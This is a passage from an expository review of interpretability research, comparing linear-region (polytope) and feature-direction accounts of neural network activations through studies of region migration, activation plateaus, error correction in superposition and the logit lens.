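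They also tracked how the boundaries move during training. Around each of about a thousand images, they marked out a tiny neighbourhood with 25 random directions as its axes and counted the neurons that switched inside it. The count usually fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training images, and then fell again for a long time. This last fall reflects the shift of boundaries towards the class border, which they call region migration. During this migration, the network also becomes harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues found similar dynamics in larger image networks and in the GELU layers of two small transformers, one of which they trained on Shakespeare.

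Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late fall in density and developed a partial theory to explain it. They proved that networks have fewer boundaries near the data when their layers represent the data in fewer dimensions. They also proved that the density near the data limits how much the output can vary there, which would help explain the improved resistance to adversarial examples.

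Region migration depends on how the network is built. Batch normalisation, a common component, rescales each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch of training examples. This pulls boundaries towards the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to two image classifiers, the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. In a larger network with batch normalisation, the density around test images kept rising. The original InceptionV1 had no batch normalisation, but the version Black and colleagues used did, which may be one reason the gap they found was so small.

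These results support the prediction about boundaries, but they don't favour regions over directions. A classifier's output has to change quickly at the border between two classes, and a ReLU network's output can bend only where a neuron switches on or off, so the network needs many boundaries there. Humayun and colleagues gave a similar explanation, though they couldn't say why the migration happens so late. The explanation applies whether or not the hidden layers store features as directions. The experiments also tested only the network's output classes, so they don't show whether boundaries separate features inside the network, such as fur and feathers.

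### Scaling an activation

The third prediction was meant to identify the range of scales over which a direction keeps its meaning, which the direction view lacked. Black and colleagues multiplied an image's activation in an early layer of InceptionV1 by a range of factors, and recorded the class scores and how dense the polytope boundaries were nearby. They expected the network's predicted class to change where the boundaries are dense.

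This was only partly true. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin (the point where every entry is zero). It peaked similarly along every direction they tried, including random ones, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range.

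Simple algebra suggests that the outer region should be sparse. If x is the activation and s the scaling factor, a neuron in the next layer with weights w and constant b switches where s(w · x) + b = 0, which happens at most once, at s = −b/(w · x). Neurons in later layers can switch more than once, but the total number of switches is finite, so beyond the last one the network is a single affine map.

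The class can change even within one linear region, because an affine map includes constants. Suppose the score for cougar is 5 + s and the score for cheetah is 2 + 2s, where s is the scaling factor. Cougar has the higher score when s is below 3 and cheetah when s is above 3, although no neuron has switched on or off. The second complaint against directions was that scaling can change the class, but this can happen without crossing a boundary.

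The comparison with an untrained network is also weaker evidence here than it looks. The untrained InceptionV1 had no shell, which suggests that training produces it, but that network gave almost the same output for every input. Black and colleagues suspected that a quirk of their version caused this, perhaps its batch normalisation.

It is also unclear how much the complaint about scale matters for language models. A reader of the forum post pointed out that layer normalisation removes the overall scale of the residual stream every time a block reads from it. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so a feature whose meaning depended on its exact scale would be easy to disrupt, and training should favour directions instead. Sharkey thought this was reasonable, and added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For example, if every boundary passed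 through the origin, scaling an activation would never take it out of its region, and the regions would essentially be directions.

### Whether polytopes are worth the cost

The same reader objected, more basically, that the direction view does not assume that networks are linear. On this view, directions have meanings when read after an activation function, and each nonlinear step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. The small network solved by hand above works like this when described in terms of its hidden layer. The reader cited a transformer that does modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face), which researchers had explained in terms of directions. Even a random ReLU network has polytopes, so exactness alone is no reason to prefer the polytope description; it also has to make trained networks easier to understand.

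Sharkey held that polytopes matter only for what a purely linear model can't explain, but that every layer contains a nonlinearity and an explanation has to deal with it somewhere. The paper argues in more detail that a complete list of a layer's feature directions wouldn't be enough to predict which neurons in the next layer will switch on, because each combination of features produces its own pattern of interference. One would have to calculate the interference case by case, unless it is always small enough to ignore.

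The nonlinear step did prove hard to explain. In 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues still called finding compact descriptions of what feed-forward layers compute an open problem. Their paper was the first rigorous case study of such a description, and it used the modular addition models that the reader had offered as a success for directions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what needs explaining. Feature directions describe a network's state between two nonlinear steps, whereas a spline code describes the path an activation takes through those steps.

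Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" whether the gains justify the drawbacks. They said polytopes add relatively little if networks mostly use linear representations. The drawback they took most seriously is that clusters don't break down into parts. If features add up, a photo of a duck on a sunny day is represented as "duck" plus "sunny". In a list of clusters, sunny ducks may be one more entry, with no stated relation to other ducks or other sunny scenes. Sharkey accepted that a region with one meaning at one level of description can be a combination of several features at a finer level. He suggested looking for directions among the spline codes instead of clustering them, but strongly expected those directions to interact, in which case adding them together wouldn't always work.

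Researchers have since made more progress by using sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the activations. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites the polytope paper for the idea that regions have one meaning where directions have several. But it also notes that sparse autoencoders recover features that largely have one meaning each, which somewhat weakens the complaint about directions having several meanings. Sharkey has moved on to a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations, which he described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

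## Plateaus and sharp transitions between activations

Black and colleagues started from a network's linear regions and looked for meaning in them. Later researchers worked from the output instead. They measured how far they could move an activation before the output changed, and so found stable regions, or plateaus.

### One path between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues illustrate the experiment with two prompts that differ only in their last token:

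- "The house at the end of the street was very"
- "The house at the end of the street was in"

Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. The experiment gradually turns one prompt into the other inside the model:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream after the first layer, at the position of the last token. Call the two activations A and B.
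2. Mix them as A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 (pure A) to 1 (pure B).
3. For each mixture, run the model on the first prompt again, but overwrite A with the mixture and let the remaining layers work on it. Researchers call this activation patching.
4. Record the activation that leaves the last layer and measure how far it is from its normal value.

If F(X) is the last-layer activation that results from patching in X, the distance is

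d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Janiak and colleagues plot d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output changed at an even pace, the plot would be a straight line. For "very" and "in" it is flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between them. The gap between the model's scores for "quiet" and "a" follows a similar curve, so the jump is also a change in what the model predicts.

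The earlier words are the same in both prompts, so at α = 1 the model computes exactly what it does for the second prompt, and only the mixtures in between are artificial.

### Rotating an activation in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel had found plateaus a few months earlier without using a second prompt (*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, 2024). They took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text, rotated each one towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68 percent of its length.

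The same rotations changed the output immediately when they started from a random activation. Heimersheim and Mendel drew the random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so those statistics can't explain the difference.

Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison of real and random activations matters because they measure change with the KL divergence, which starts out flat for any smooth model. It is zero when nothing has moved and can't go below zero, so at first it grows with the square of the change. This flattens both kinds of curve, but only the real activations had plateaus. They also saw plateaus in the distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't automatically start out flat.

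They warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations that never occur in normal use. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) used more realistic synthetic activations, built by adding up sparse autoencoder directions. Real activations still had more pronounced plateaus than these synthetic ones.

### Larger models and longer training

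Janiak and colleagues repeated their experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from two families, OLMo and Qwen2. The median curve jumped more sharply in the larger models. But a median blurs jumps that occur at different values of α, so it can sharpen merely because the jumps line up. They therefore also measured the steepest slope of each curve, where a slope of 1 means change at an even pace, and found that it rose with model size too.

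Part of the effect of size may be due to depth, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. But depth can't explain any difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers.

Training also made the curves steeper. They were close to straight lines in randomly initialised OLMo models and steepened as training went on, levelling off earlier in the smaller model than in the larger one. Janiak and colleagues also took flat slices through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely the model's output there matched its outputs for those three. Before training the colours blended smoothly, and later they formed solid patches with sharp borders. Some patches seemed to split in two during training, so the steeper curves may reflect new regions as well as sharper borders between old ones.

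When the passages are unrelated, however, the end of the path is no longer a normal state of the model, because the patched activation comes from the second passage while the words before it still come from the first. These curves therefore describe swapping the last token within a fixed context more than moving from one passage to another.

Longer training doesn't always sharpen a border. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with 250 tokens. Any token of category M had to be followed by one of category N, and any token of category P by one of category Q. A model represents each input token as a vector, called its embedding. They fed the models points on the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding, as if these points were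 token embeddings.

In the smallest model, a border between "predict N" and "predict Q" was visible after 550 training steps and remained stable until the run ended at step 5,000. In the largest model, the border formed by step 300, had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared. By then, even the exact average of the M embeddings no longer led the model to predict N. Wang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since the model came to give sensible answers only at the embeddings of real tokens. They trained that model for 500,000 steps on a few thousand short sequences. A large language model trains on most of its text only a few times, so it may not show the same decay.

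### How the layers build a plateau

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a thesis proposal (Nonaka, 2026), describes how Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They again used prompts that differ only in the last token, but moved along an arc instead of a straight line so that the mixtures didn't become unusually short. They also measured each output's distance from both end points, because d(α) measures only the distance from the first output and would stay flat if the output moved in a circle around it.

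The plateaus built up gradually across layers. When Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activation after each successive layer, the flat parts became flatter and the jump sharper. Patching at a later layer, which left fewer layers to run, gave a gentler curve. When they fixed the number of layers between patching and recording, plateaus appeared wherever they patched, though early layers sharpened them somewhat more than late ones. All the layers seem to contribute in much the same way.

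A simple calculation shows how small contributions from each layer can add up. Suppose a point lies a fraction t of the way from A to B, and each layer moves it to 3t² − 2t³. This function is a mild S-curve, only 1.5 times steeper than a straight line at its midpoint. A point that starts 30 percent of the way along moves to 22 percent after one layer, 12 percent after two, 4 percent after three and 0.5 percent after four. By symmetry, a point that starts at 70 percent ends at 99.5 percent. After four layers, the combined curve is about five times steeper than a straight line at its midpoint, and after ten layers it is nearly 58 times steeper.

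To find out which part of each layer was responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type of block at a time, replacing its output at every point of the path with its average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely, so the plateaus depend on how the feed-forward outputs vary along the path. The experiment doesn't identify what the feed-forward blocks compute there. Freezing them also removes most of the model's nonlinearity, which would probably straighten the curve whatever they compute.

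A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, which rescales vectors according to their length, produced almost identical curves. This suggests that the normalisation contributes little to the plateaus. However, this version was made by removing the normalisation from the ordinary model and training it further, so the feed-forward blocks may have learned to do some of the same rescaling. A model trained without normalisation from the start might develop plateaus differently, or not at all.

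Shinkle and Heimersheim then computed the Jacobian of the feed-forward blocks at each point of the path. Its norm, which measures how strongly a block's output responds to small changes in its input, was low along the plateaus and spiked at the jump. The spike was narrower in later layers. They expected this because earlier layers have already pulled most of the mixtures towards one end or the other, leaving few near the border.

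### Many linear regions in one plateau

If feed-forward blocks create the plateaus, the jumps might occur where many neurons switch on or off. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this by measuring boundary density at each step along the path, in nearly the same way Black and colleagues had on InceptionV1. The density rose at the jump in almost every layer, and didn't rise for a pair of prompts without a plateau. But the rise was only moderate, and many neurons also switched within the plateaus.

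Janiak and colleagues saw hundreds or thousands of gates change sign between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, which has about 117,000 gates, 4,864 of them in the last layer. A plateau therefore contains a very large number of linear regions, and crossing most of their boundaries has little effect on the output.

Linear regions may still be larger around real activations than elsewhere. Transformers often develop massive activations, in which one or a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. The distance from an activation x to the boundary of a neuron with weights w and constant b is |w · x + b|/‖w‖. If entry xₖ is much larger than all the others, this is roughly |wₖxₖ|/‖w‖, which grows in proportion to the large entry. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that if the same entry dominates at every layer of a ReLU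 network, making it large enough keeps every boundary beyond any chosen distance from the input. This effect would put the first boundary farther from real activations, but Janiak and colleagues found that a path between two prompts still crosses a great many boundaries.

### What could produce the curve by itself

A jump in a model's output can come from the way researchers measure it, most obviously from the softmax, which turns the model's scores into probabilities. Suppose the score of one word minus the score of another rises evenly from −10 to 10 along a path, and no other word matters. The probability of the first word is 0.7 percent a quarter of the way along, 50 percent at the middle and 99.3 percent at three quarters. This looks like two plateaus with a sharp transition between them, even though the difference in scores changed at a constant rate. Janiak and colleagues measured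 d(α) before the model computes its scores, so the final softmax can't have caused the jump they found. Every attention block also contains a softmax, but Shinkle and Heimersheim's freezing experiment suggests that those matter little.

The straight path between A and B could also cause the sharp transitions. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, their midpoint is only 71 percent as long as either. Layer normalisation restores the length, so equal steps along the path turn the vector most in the middle. But this raises the steepest slope only from 1 to about 1.27, while many of Janiak and colleagues' pairs had slopes above 10. The plateaus also appear along an arc instead of a straight line.

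Dividing by d(1), the total change, is a more serious problem. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves for prompts they considered similar, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". They concluded that both activations probably lie in the same stable region. But after the division, a curve that rises steadily to 0.5 looks the same as one that rises steadily to 50. The two activations may well share a plateau if the total change is 0.5, but there is no plateau between them if it is 50. The undivided distances would distinguish these cases, but the published curves don't show them.

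It is also unclear what kind of similarity the regions reflect. Janiak and colleagues call it semantic, but one of their dissimilar pairs is "to call her" and "to call him", which are close in meaning. The model predicts "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second, so the regions may depend more on what comes next than on what the words mean. In the 1,000-pair experiment, pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and those with slopes above 10 had different ones. After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mostly the last token, so much of this result may depend on whether two passages end in the same token. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts.

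Where a plateau ends also depends on the tolerance r used to define it, and a larger r gives a larger plateau. Nonaka defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of activations, including that one, whose outputs lie within r of its output. Under this definition, every activation in every continuous network has a plateau of some size, even when the weights are random. The plateau's size is informative only where its border is so steep that the exact choice of r hardly matters, so the steepness of the border is more useful evidence than the existence of a flat region.

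These models' activation spaces have 896 to 4,096 dimensions, and lines and flat slices cover very little of them. A jump on the straight path between two activations shows that a border crosses that path. A curved path might still avoid the border, and then the two plateaus would be parts of a single region.

A border that looks like a clean line in a coarse slice can be badly fragmented at a finer scale. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examined points where a model's top two candidates for the next token were almost tied. On a fine grid of microscopic changes around such a point, neighbouring cells had different predictions about 16 percent of the time, and the cells with the same prediction formed many disconnected pieces. This is compatible with the plateaus, which appear under much larger movements that mostly start far from a tie.

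### Replications on newer models

Janiak and colleagues reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", Google's family of open models. A newer paper, *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), an early research update, did find plateaus in Gemma. It rotated activations in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, and small rotations hardly changed the output of any of them. The Gemma result held when the activation's length was free to change and when the change in output was measured as KL divergence. The plateaus were weaker after patching at layer 8 than at layer 2, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large.

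*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later extended the finding to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Both sets of experiments recorded the response at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer is known to behave unusually. Janiak and colleagues recorded it after the last layer, which may be why Gemma looked like an exception. They also didn't specify which Gemma model they used, and they moved between pairs of prompts instead of rotating single activations.

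The most thorough replication is by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. After scaling two activations to the same length, they drew a circle through both, centred on the origin, and passed every point on it through several middle layers. They measured how far the output moved per degree of rotation. This speed peaked between two real activations, at what they call a velocity barrier, and was low on either side of the peak.

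Imitation activations had no such barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues made one kind by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and another by shuffling the values of each entry separately across real activations. Given one real pair and one imitation pair, picking the pair with the higher barrier would identify the real pair 94 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of imitation.

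This result differs from what Heimersheim and Mendel saw in GPT-2 small, where random activations had no plateau. In the newer models, a single imitation activation also lay in a slow stretch, and the speed at that activation didn't distinguish it from a real one. The two kinds differed only when compared in pairs, where imitations tended to share one slow stretch while real activations had their own. The studies could disagree because Finlayson and colleagues passed activations through only a few layers, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel used nearly all of GPT-2 small. After a single layer, the speed profiles of real and imitation activations did not differ significantly.

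In some tests, Finlayson and colleagues also removed all the preceding text except a start marker, to isolate the feed-forward blocks. That makes the mechanism easier to study but moves the model further from normal use. The largest model in any of these replications has 9 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the borders keep sharpening in much larger models.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the slow stretches as basins that attract activations and correct errors in them. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) found a more complicated pattern in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. It modelled how the layers' updates turn an activation and looked for directions that the updates would leave nearly unchanged. Only 9 of the 111 candidates attracted nearby activations from every side, as a basin would, while 11 pushed them away. The other 91 were saddles, which pull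 activations in along some directions and push them away along others. A plateau measured along one path may therefore be flat only in some directions.

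## Whether plateaus favour regions or directions

Either view could explain a plateau with a sharp border because, as noted earlier, a network that corrects for interference between feature directions could have plateaus too. To tell the views apart, researchers have looked at the shape of the plateaus and at which activations have them.

### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

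Most of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained only stored and recovered features, though some also computed the features' absolute values. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how networks could do more general computations on features in superposition. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present at once. The basic task is to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are present. A network could use one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but m features would then need about m²/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random group of features, so that it turns on when at least two of them are present. To check one pair, they average all the neurons connected to both of its features. Other features sometimes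 turn on a few of these neurons, but averaging dilutes their effect. This method needs fewer neurons than there are features.

The answers are slightly wrong, however, and the next layer uses them as input. If each layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, and present features could no longer be distinguished from absent ones. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each layer of computation with one that only reduces interference. They proved that a network built this way, with d neurons per layer, can compute with roughly d^1.5 features across many layers.

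For a single feature, two neurons are enough to correct errors:

c(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

The result is 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x from 0.75 upwards, with a steep ramp in between. A reading of 0.1 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1. (The layers in the proof share neurons between features, because there are more features than neurons.)

The same function would produce the curves that Janiak and colleagues found between two prompts. At a fraction α of the way from activation A to activation B, features only in A have strength 1 − α and features only in B have strength α. The correction restores exactly A's features up to α = 0.25 and exactly B's from α = 0.75. The output therefore changes only between these two points, even though every feature is a direction.

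This works only for features that are either on or off. If a feature's strength carries information, rounding it to 0 or 1 loses that information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is limited by its assumptions that features are binary and that few are present at once. They called the plateaus in GPT-2 small "weak evidence" for error correction.

Researchers are still working out how much interference a network can tolerate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied a single layer that reads features stored along random directions. With k features present in d dimensions, the interference on one reading is about √(k/d). For 100 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16, while a feature that is present gives a reading of 1.

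Li and colleagues then calculated how many dimensions the layer needs to decide, for every pair of m features, whether both are present. When k is very small compared with m, the number ranges from about 2k log m to 16k log m. It depends on where the layer puts its thresholds, and on whether every answer must be right on nearly all inputs or the average number of errors must also approach zero. The second standard is stricter because many pairs share the same features, so one unlucky input can cause many errors at once. These results don't cover how errors build up over several layers, the problem for which Hänni and colleagues need error correction.

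### Plateaus without superposition

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's forum post objected that the plateaus would appear even without superposition, given two ordinary assumptions. The first is that the model behaves correctly. If someone asks it the same multiple-choice question after different sets of worked examples, the activations will differ slightly but the answer should stay the same, so the output can't be very sensitive to small changes around real activations. Training doesn't require the same stability around activations that never occur.

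The second assumption is that the model reads each feature along a direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. Moving an activation 10 units in a random direction therefore changes the model's reading of a feature by only about 0.36, compared with 10 for the same move along the feature's own direction.

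Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it, but argued that a model's correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model achieves it. The argument about random directions is also incomplete. It explains why the output changes slowly, but a flat stretch followed by a jump also needs a nonlinear step somewhere. Heimersheim thought some form of error correction was still necessary, though it need not be the kind Hänni and colleagues describe. Any mechanism in which a signal has to pass a threshold might be enough, and ReLUs provide thresholds whether or not features are in superposition.

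Superposition does predict that an activation should leave a plateau sooner when it moves along a feature direction than when it moves the same distance in another direction, because error correction has to suppress interference while letting real features through.

### Sensitive directions and a better baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel tried to test this in GPT-2 small. They had no list of the model's features, so they used the direction from one real activation to another. The difference between two real activations should contain a couple of hundred features, about half with a minus sign, while a random direction should be spread over many more. The output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real one than when they moved it towards a random one with matching statistics.

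Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving an activation x toward a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which also removes part of x. At 30 percent of the way, the model receives 0.7x + 0.3t, in which all the original features are 30 percent weaker. The output may change because of this loss and not because of what t adds. Lee and Heimersheim therefore left x intact and added the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂. If features are directions, t₁ − t₂ is still a sum of features.

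The comparison covered about two million tokens. Directions that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than directions that didn't, for both real and random targets. When the original was left in place, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random activations with matching statistics. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

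The correction removed much of the earlier evidence for feature directions but is only weak evidence against them. A sum of a couple of hundred features with mixed signs may affect the model much as random noise does, so the experiment could easily have missed a special sensitivity to single features. Directions from sparse autoencoders should come closer to single features. They all had more effect than completely random directions, but only some had more effect than differences between random activations, and others had less, depending on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that describe each activation with fewer directions gave larger effects.

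The new baseline also mostly resolved a puzzle about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to affect the output far more than a random change of the same size. At layer 6, where Lee and Heimersheim did most of their experiments, the replacement had about the same effect as a realistic random change, though the comparison varied between layers.

### Measuring the shape of a plateau

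A sharper test compares single feature directions with mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) carried it out in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, mainly on Gemma-2-9B:

1. Take the activation after an early layer, at the last token of a short piece of web text.
2. Choose two candidate feature directions and adjust them so that they are at right angles to each other and to the activation.
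3. Rotate the activation towards the first direction, keeping its length fixed, and record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Do the same for the second direction and for a range of mixtures.
4. Take the median response over 30 pieces of text, and find the angle at which it crosses a set threshold. This is the angle at which the plateau breaks.

A rotation by a given angle shrinks the original activation by the same amount whatever the rotation's direction, so this method avoids the flaw in the earlier experiment.

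Let u be the distance moved along the first direction, divided by the distance at which that direction alone breaks the plateau, and let v be the same for the second direction. (For a rotation, distance here means the sine of the angle.) Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the plateau's border with the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

which is called a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle. As p grows, the circle bulges at the diagonals and approaches a square. In a square, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau breaks only when the activation crosses one of the two.

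If p = 2, the border is a circle, which looks the same however it is turned, so the border would be the same even if the real features lay at 45 degrees to the chosen pair. If p = 4, the border depends on which pair is chosen. A step of length 1 along a single direction gives 1⁴ = 1, while a step of the same length along an even mixture has about 0.71 in each direction and gives 0.71⁴ + 0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A step along the mixture therefore has to be longer to leave the plateau.

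The argument also holds in more dimensions and when some directions are more sensitive than others. With p = 2, the border is a stretched sphere with one axis per dimension. Superposition involves more features than dimensions, so not every feature can have its own axis. Even without superposition, a mixture of the two most sensitive features would break the plateau sooner than the least sensitive feature would on its own. Error correction that favours features over everything else therefore needs p above 2.

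Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are average differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 they used covered natural languages, programming languages, and concepts like gender and wealth. SAE directions came from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma's activations. The third kind came from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The controls were random directions, averaged differences between unrelated activations, and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

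| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |
| Fully independent thresholds | no limit | – | 41% |

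The contrastive result held in all six models they tried, each from a different family. It also held when they changed the layers, threshold, source of the text or way of measuring the response, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The averaged random differences are the most useful control, because they differ from contrastive directions only in that the paired texts have no concept in common.

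### How large the effect is

The last column of the table follows from the formula for the border. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at distance 1. An even mixture at distance r has r/√2 in each direction, so it reaches the border when 2(r/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives

r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2, r is exactly 1, so mixing makes no difference. At p = 2.42, r is 1.06, so the mixture has to go about 6 percent further than a single direction to break the plateau. If a single direction broke it at 30 degrees, the mixture would break it at about 32. With fully independent thresholds, r would be √2, and the mixture would have to go 41 percent further.

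The effect is therefore real but small, and the borders are much closer to circles than to squares. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true effect is larger, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. They checked this on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Along its features, which are known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, so an even mixture has to go 12 to 15 percent further. When they tilted the test directions until the overlap with the true features was about 0.8, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, about what they found in language models.

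So even a network that does correct errors need not come near 41 percent. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on this network's exact values because it has only two layers, binary features and an activation function, the cube of tanh, that strongly suppresses small signals. The result makes a larger effect in language models plausible but doesn't show how far off the candidate directions are.

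A high p also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find features by searching for the directions with the highest p, but early attempts turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. This makes the MELBO result harder to interpret, because MELBO selects directions for their large effect on the model. A direction chosen for being unusually sensitive will tend to beat mixtures that include it, whether or not it is a feature.

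### Sums of features without plateaus

If an activation is simply a sum of features, and error correction protects each feature, then a new sum of the same kind should have a plateau too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split real activations into directions and strengths, replaced the directions, and added everything up again. In one version, each replacement was active about as often as the original. Another also matched each original direction's angle to the strongest direction in the activation.

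The synthetic activations worked fairly well as targets. Giglemiani and colleagues moved a real activation towards a target in steps of half a unit and recorded when the output changed fastest. On average, this happened after 41 steps for real targets, 52 for random ones, 50 for synthetic ones, and 43 for synthetic ones whose angles were also matched. But much of the gain from matching angles arose because those targets were closer to the starting point. As a fraction of the path, the fastest change came at nearly the same point for the two synthetic versions (57 and 56 percent), compared with 52 percent for real targets and 65 percent for random ones. Like Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment, this one also subtracts the original activation along the way.

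The synthetic activations did much worse as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each starting activation towards a random one and counted the steps until the output had shifted by a fixed amount. Real activations took the most steps. Synthetic activations with matched angles took about as many as random ones, and those without matched angles took even fewer. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction explained little of the gap between real and synthetic activations.

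This is a problem for a simple direction account, on which it shouldn't matter which features occur together. The region view can easily explain it, since on that view training produces plateaus only where real activations occur. But a defender of directions can reply that the autoencoder's directions may not be the model's features, and that the experiment covered only one layer of GPT-2 small. The proof by Hänni and colleagues also assumes that few features are present in the input, and likewise at every later layer. Real text may meet this condition while arbitrary combinations of features do not, in which case the theory doesn't guarantee a plateau around those combinations.

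Giglemiani and colleagues found that even on the plateaus around real activations, the output usually drifted at a steady rate before the jump. Under the simplest theory, the two-neuron correction above, the output would not change at all before the jump. Some of the disturbance evidently gets through, as it would if the model corrected only some features or corrected them only partly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest another explanation that doesn't need fixed feature directions. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the model may pull activations back when they stray from it. The directions that matter could then change from one part of the surface to another, much as in the region view. Their test doesn't settle this, because they took the median over 30 starting activations before fitting the border. In their example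 with wealth and gender, the candidate directions had more effect than random ones for at least 63 percent of the starting activations at every angle, so at a given angle they may not have for up to 37 percent. Fitting p separately around each activation would show whether the same directions are special everywhere.

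## The logit lens and other linear readouts

Researchers find plateaus by moving an activation and watching the output. They can also find out what an activation contains without moving it, by multiplying it by a matrix. If the same matrix gives sensible results on every input, that is some evidence that the model stores information along directions, but less than it seems, partly because every linear readout also divides activation space into regions.

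### Reading a middle layer as words

A language model turns its last activation into a prediction in two steps. It normalises the activation, then takes the dot product with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These word vectors form the unembedding matrix, W, and the resulting scores are called logits. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020, applies the same two steps to an activation h from an earlier layer:

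logits = W · norm(h)

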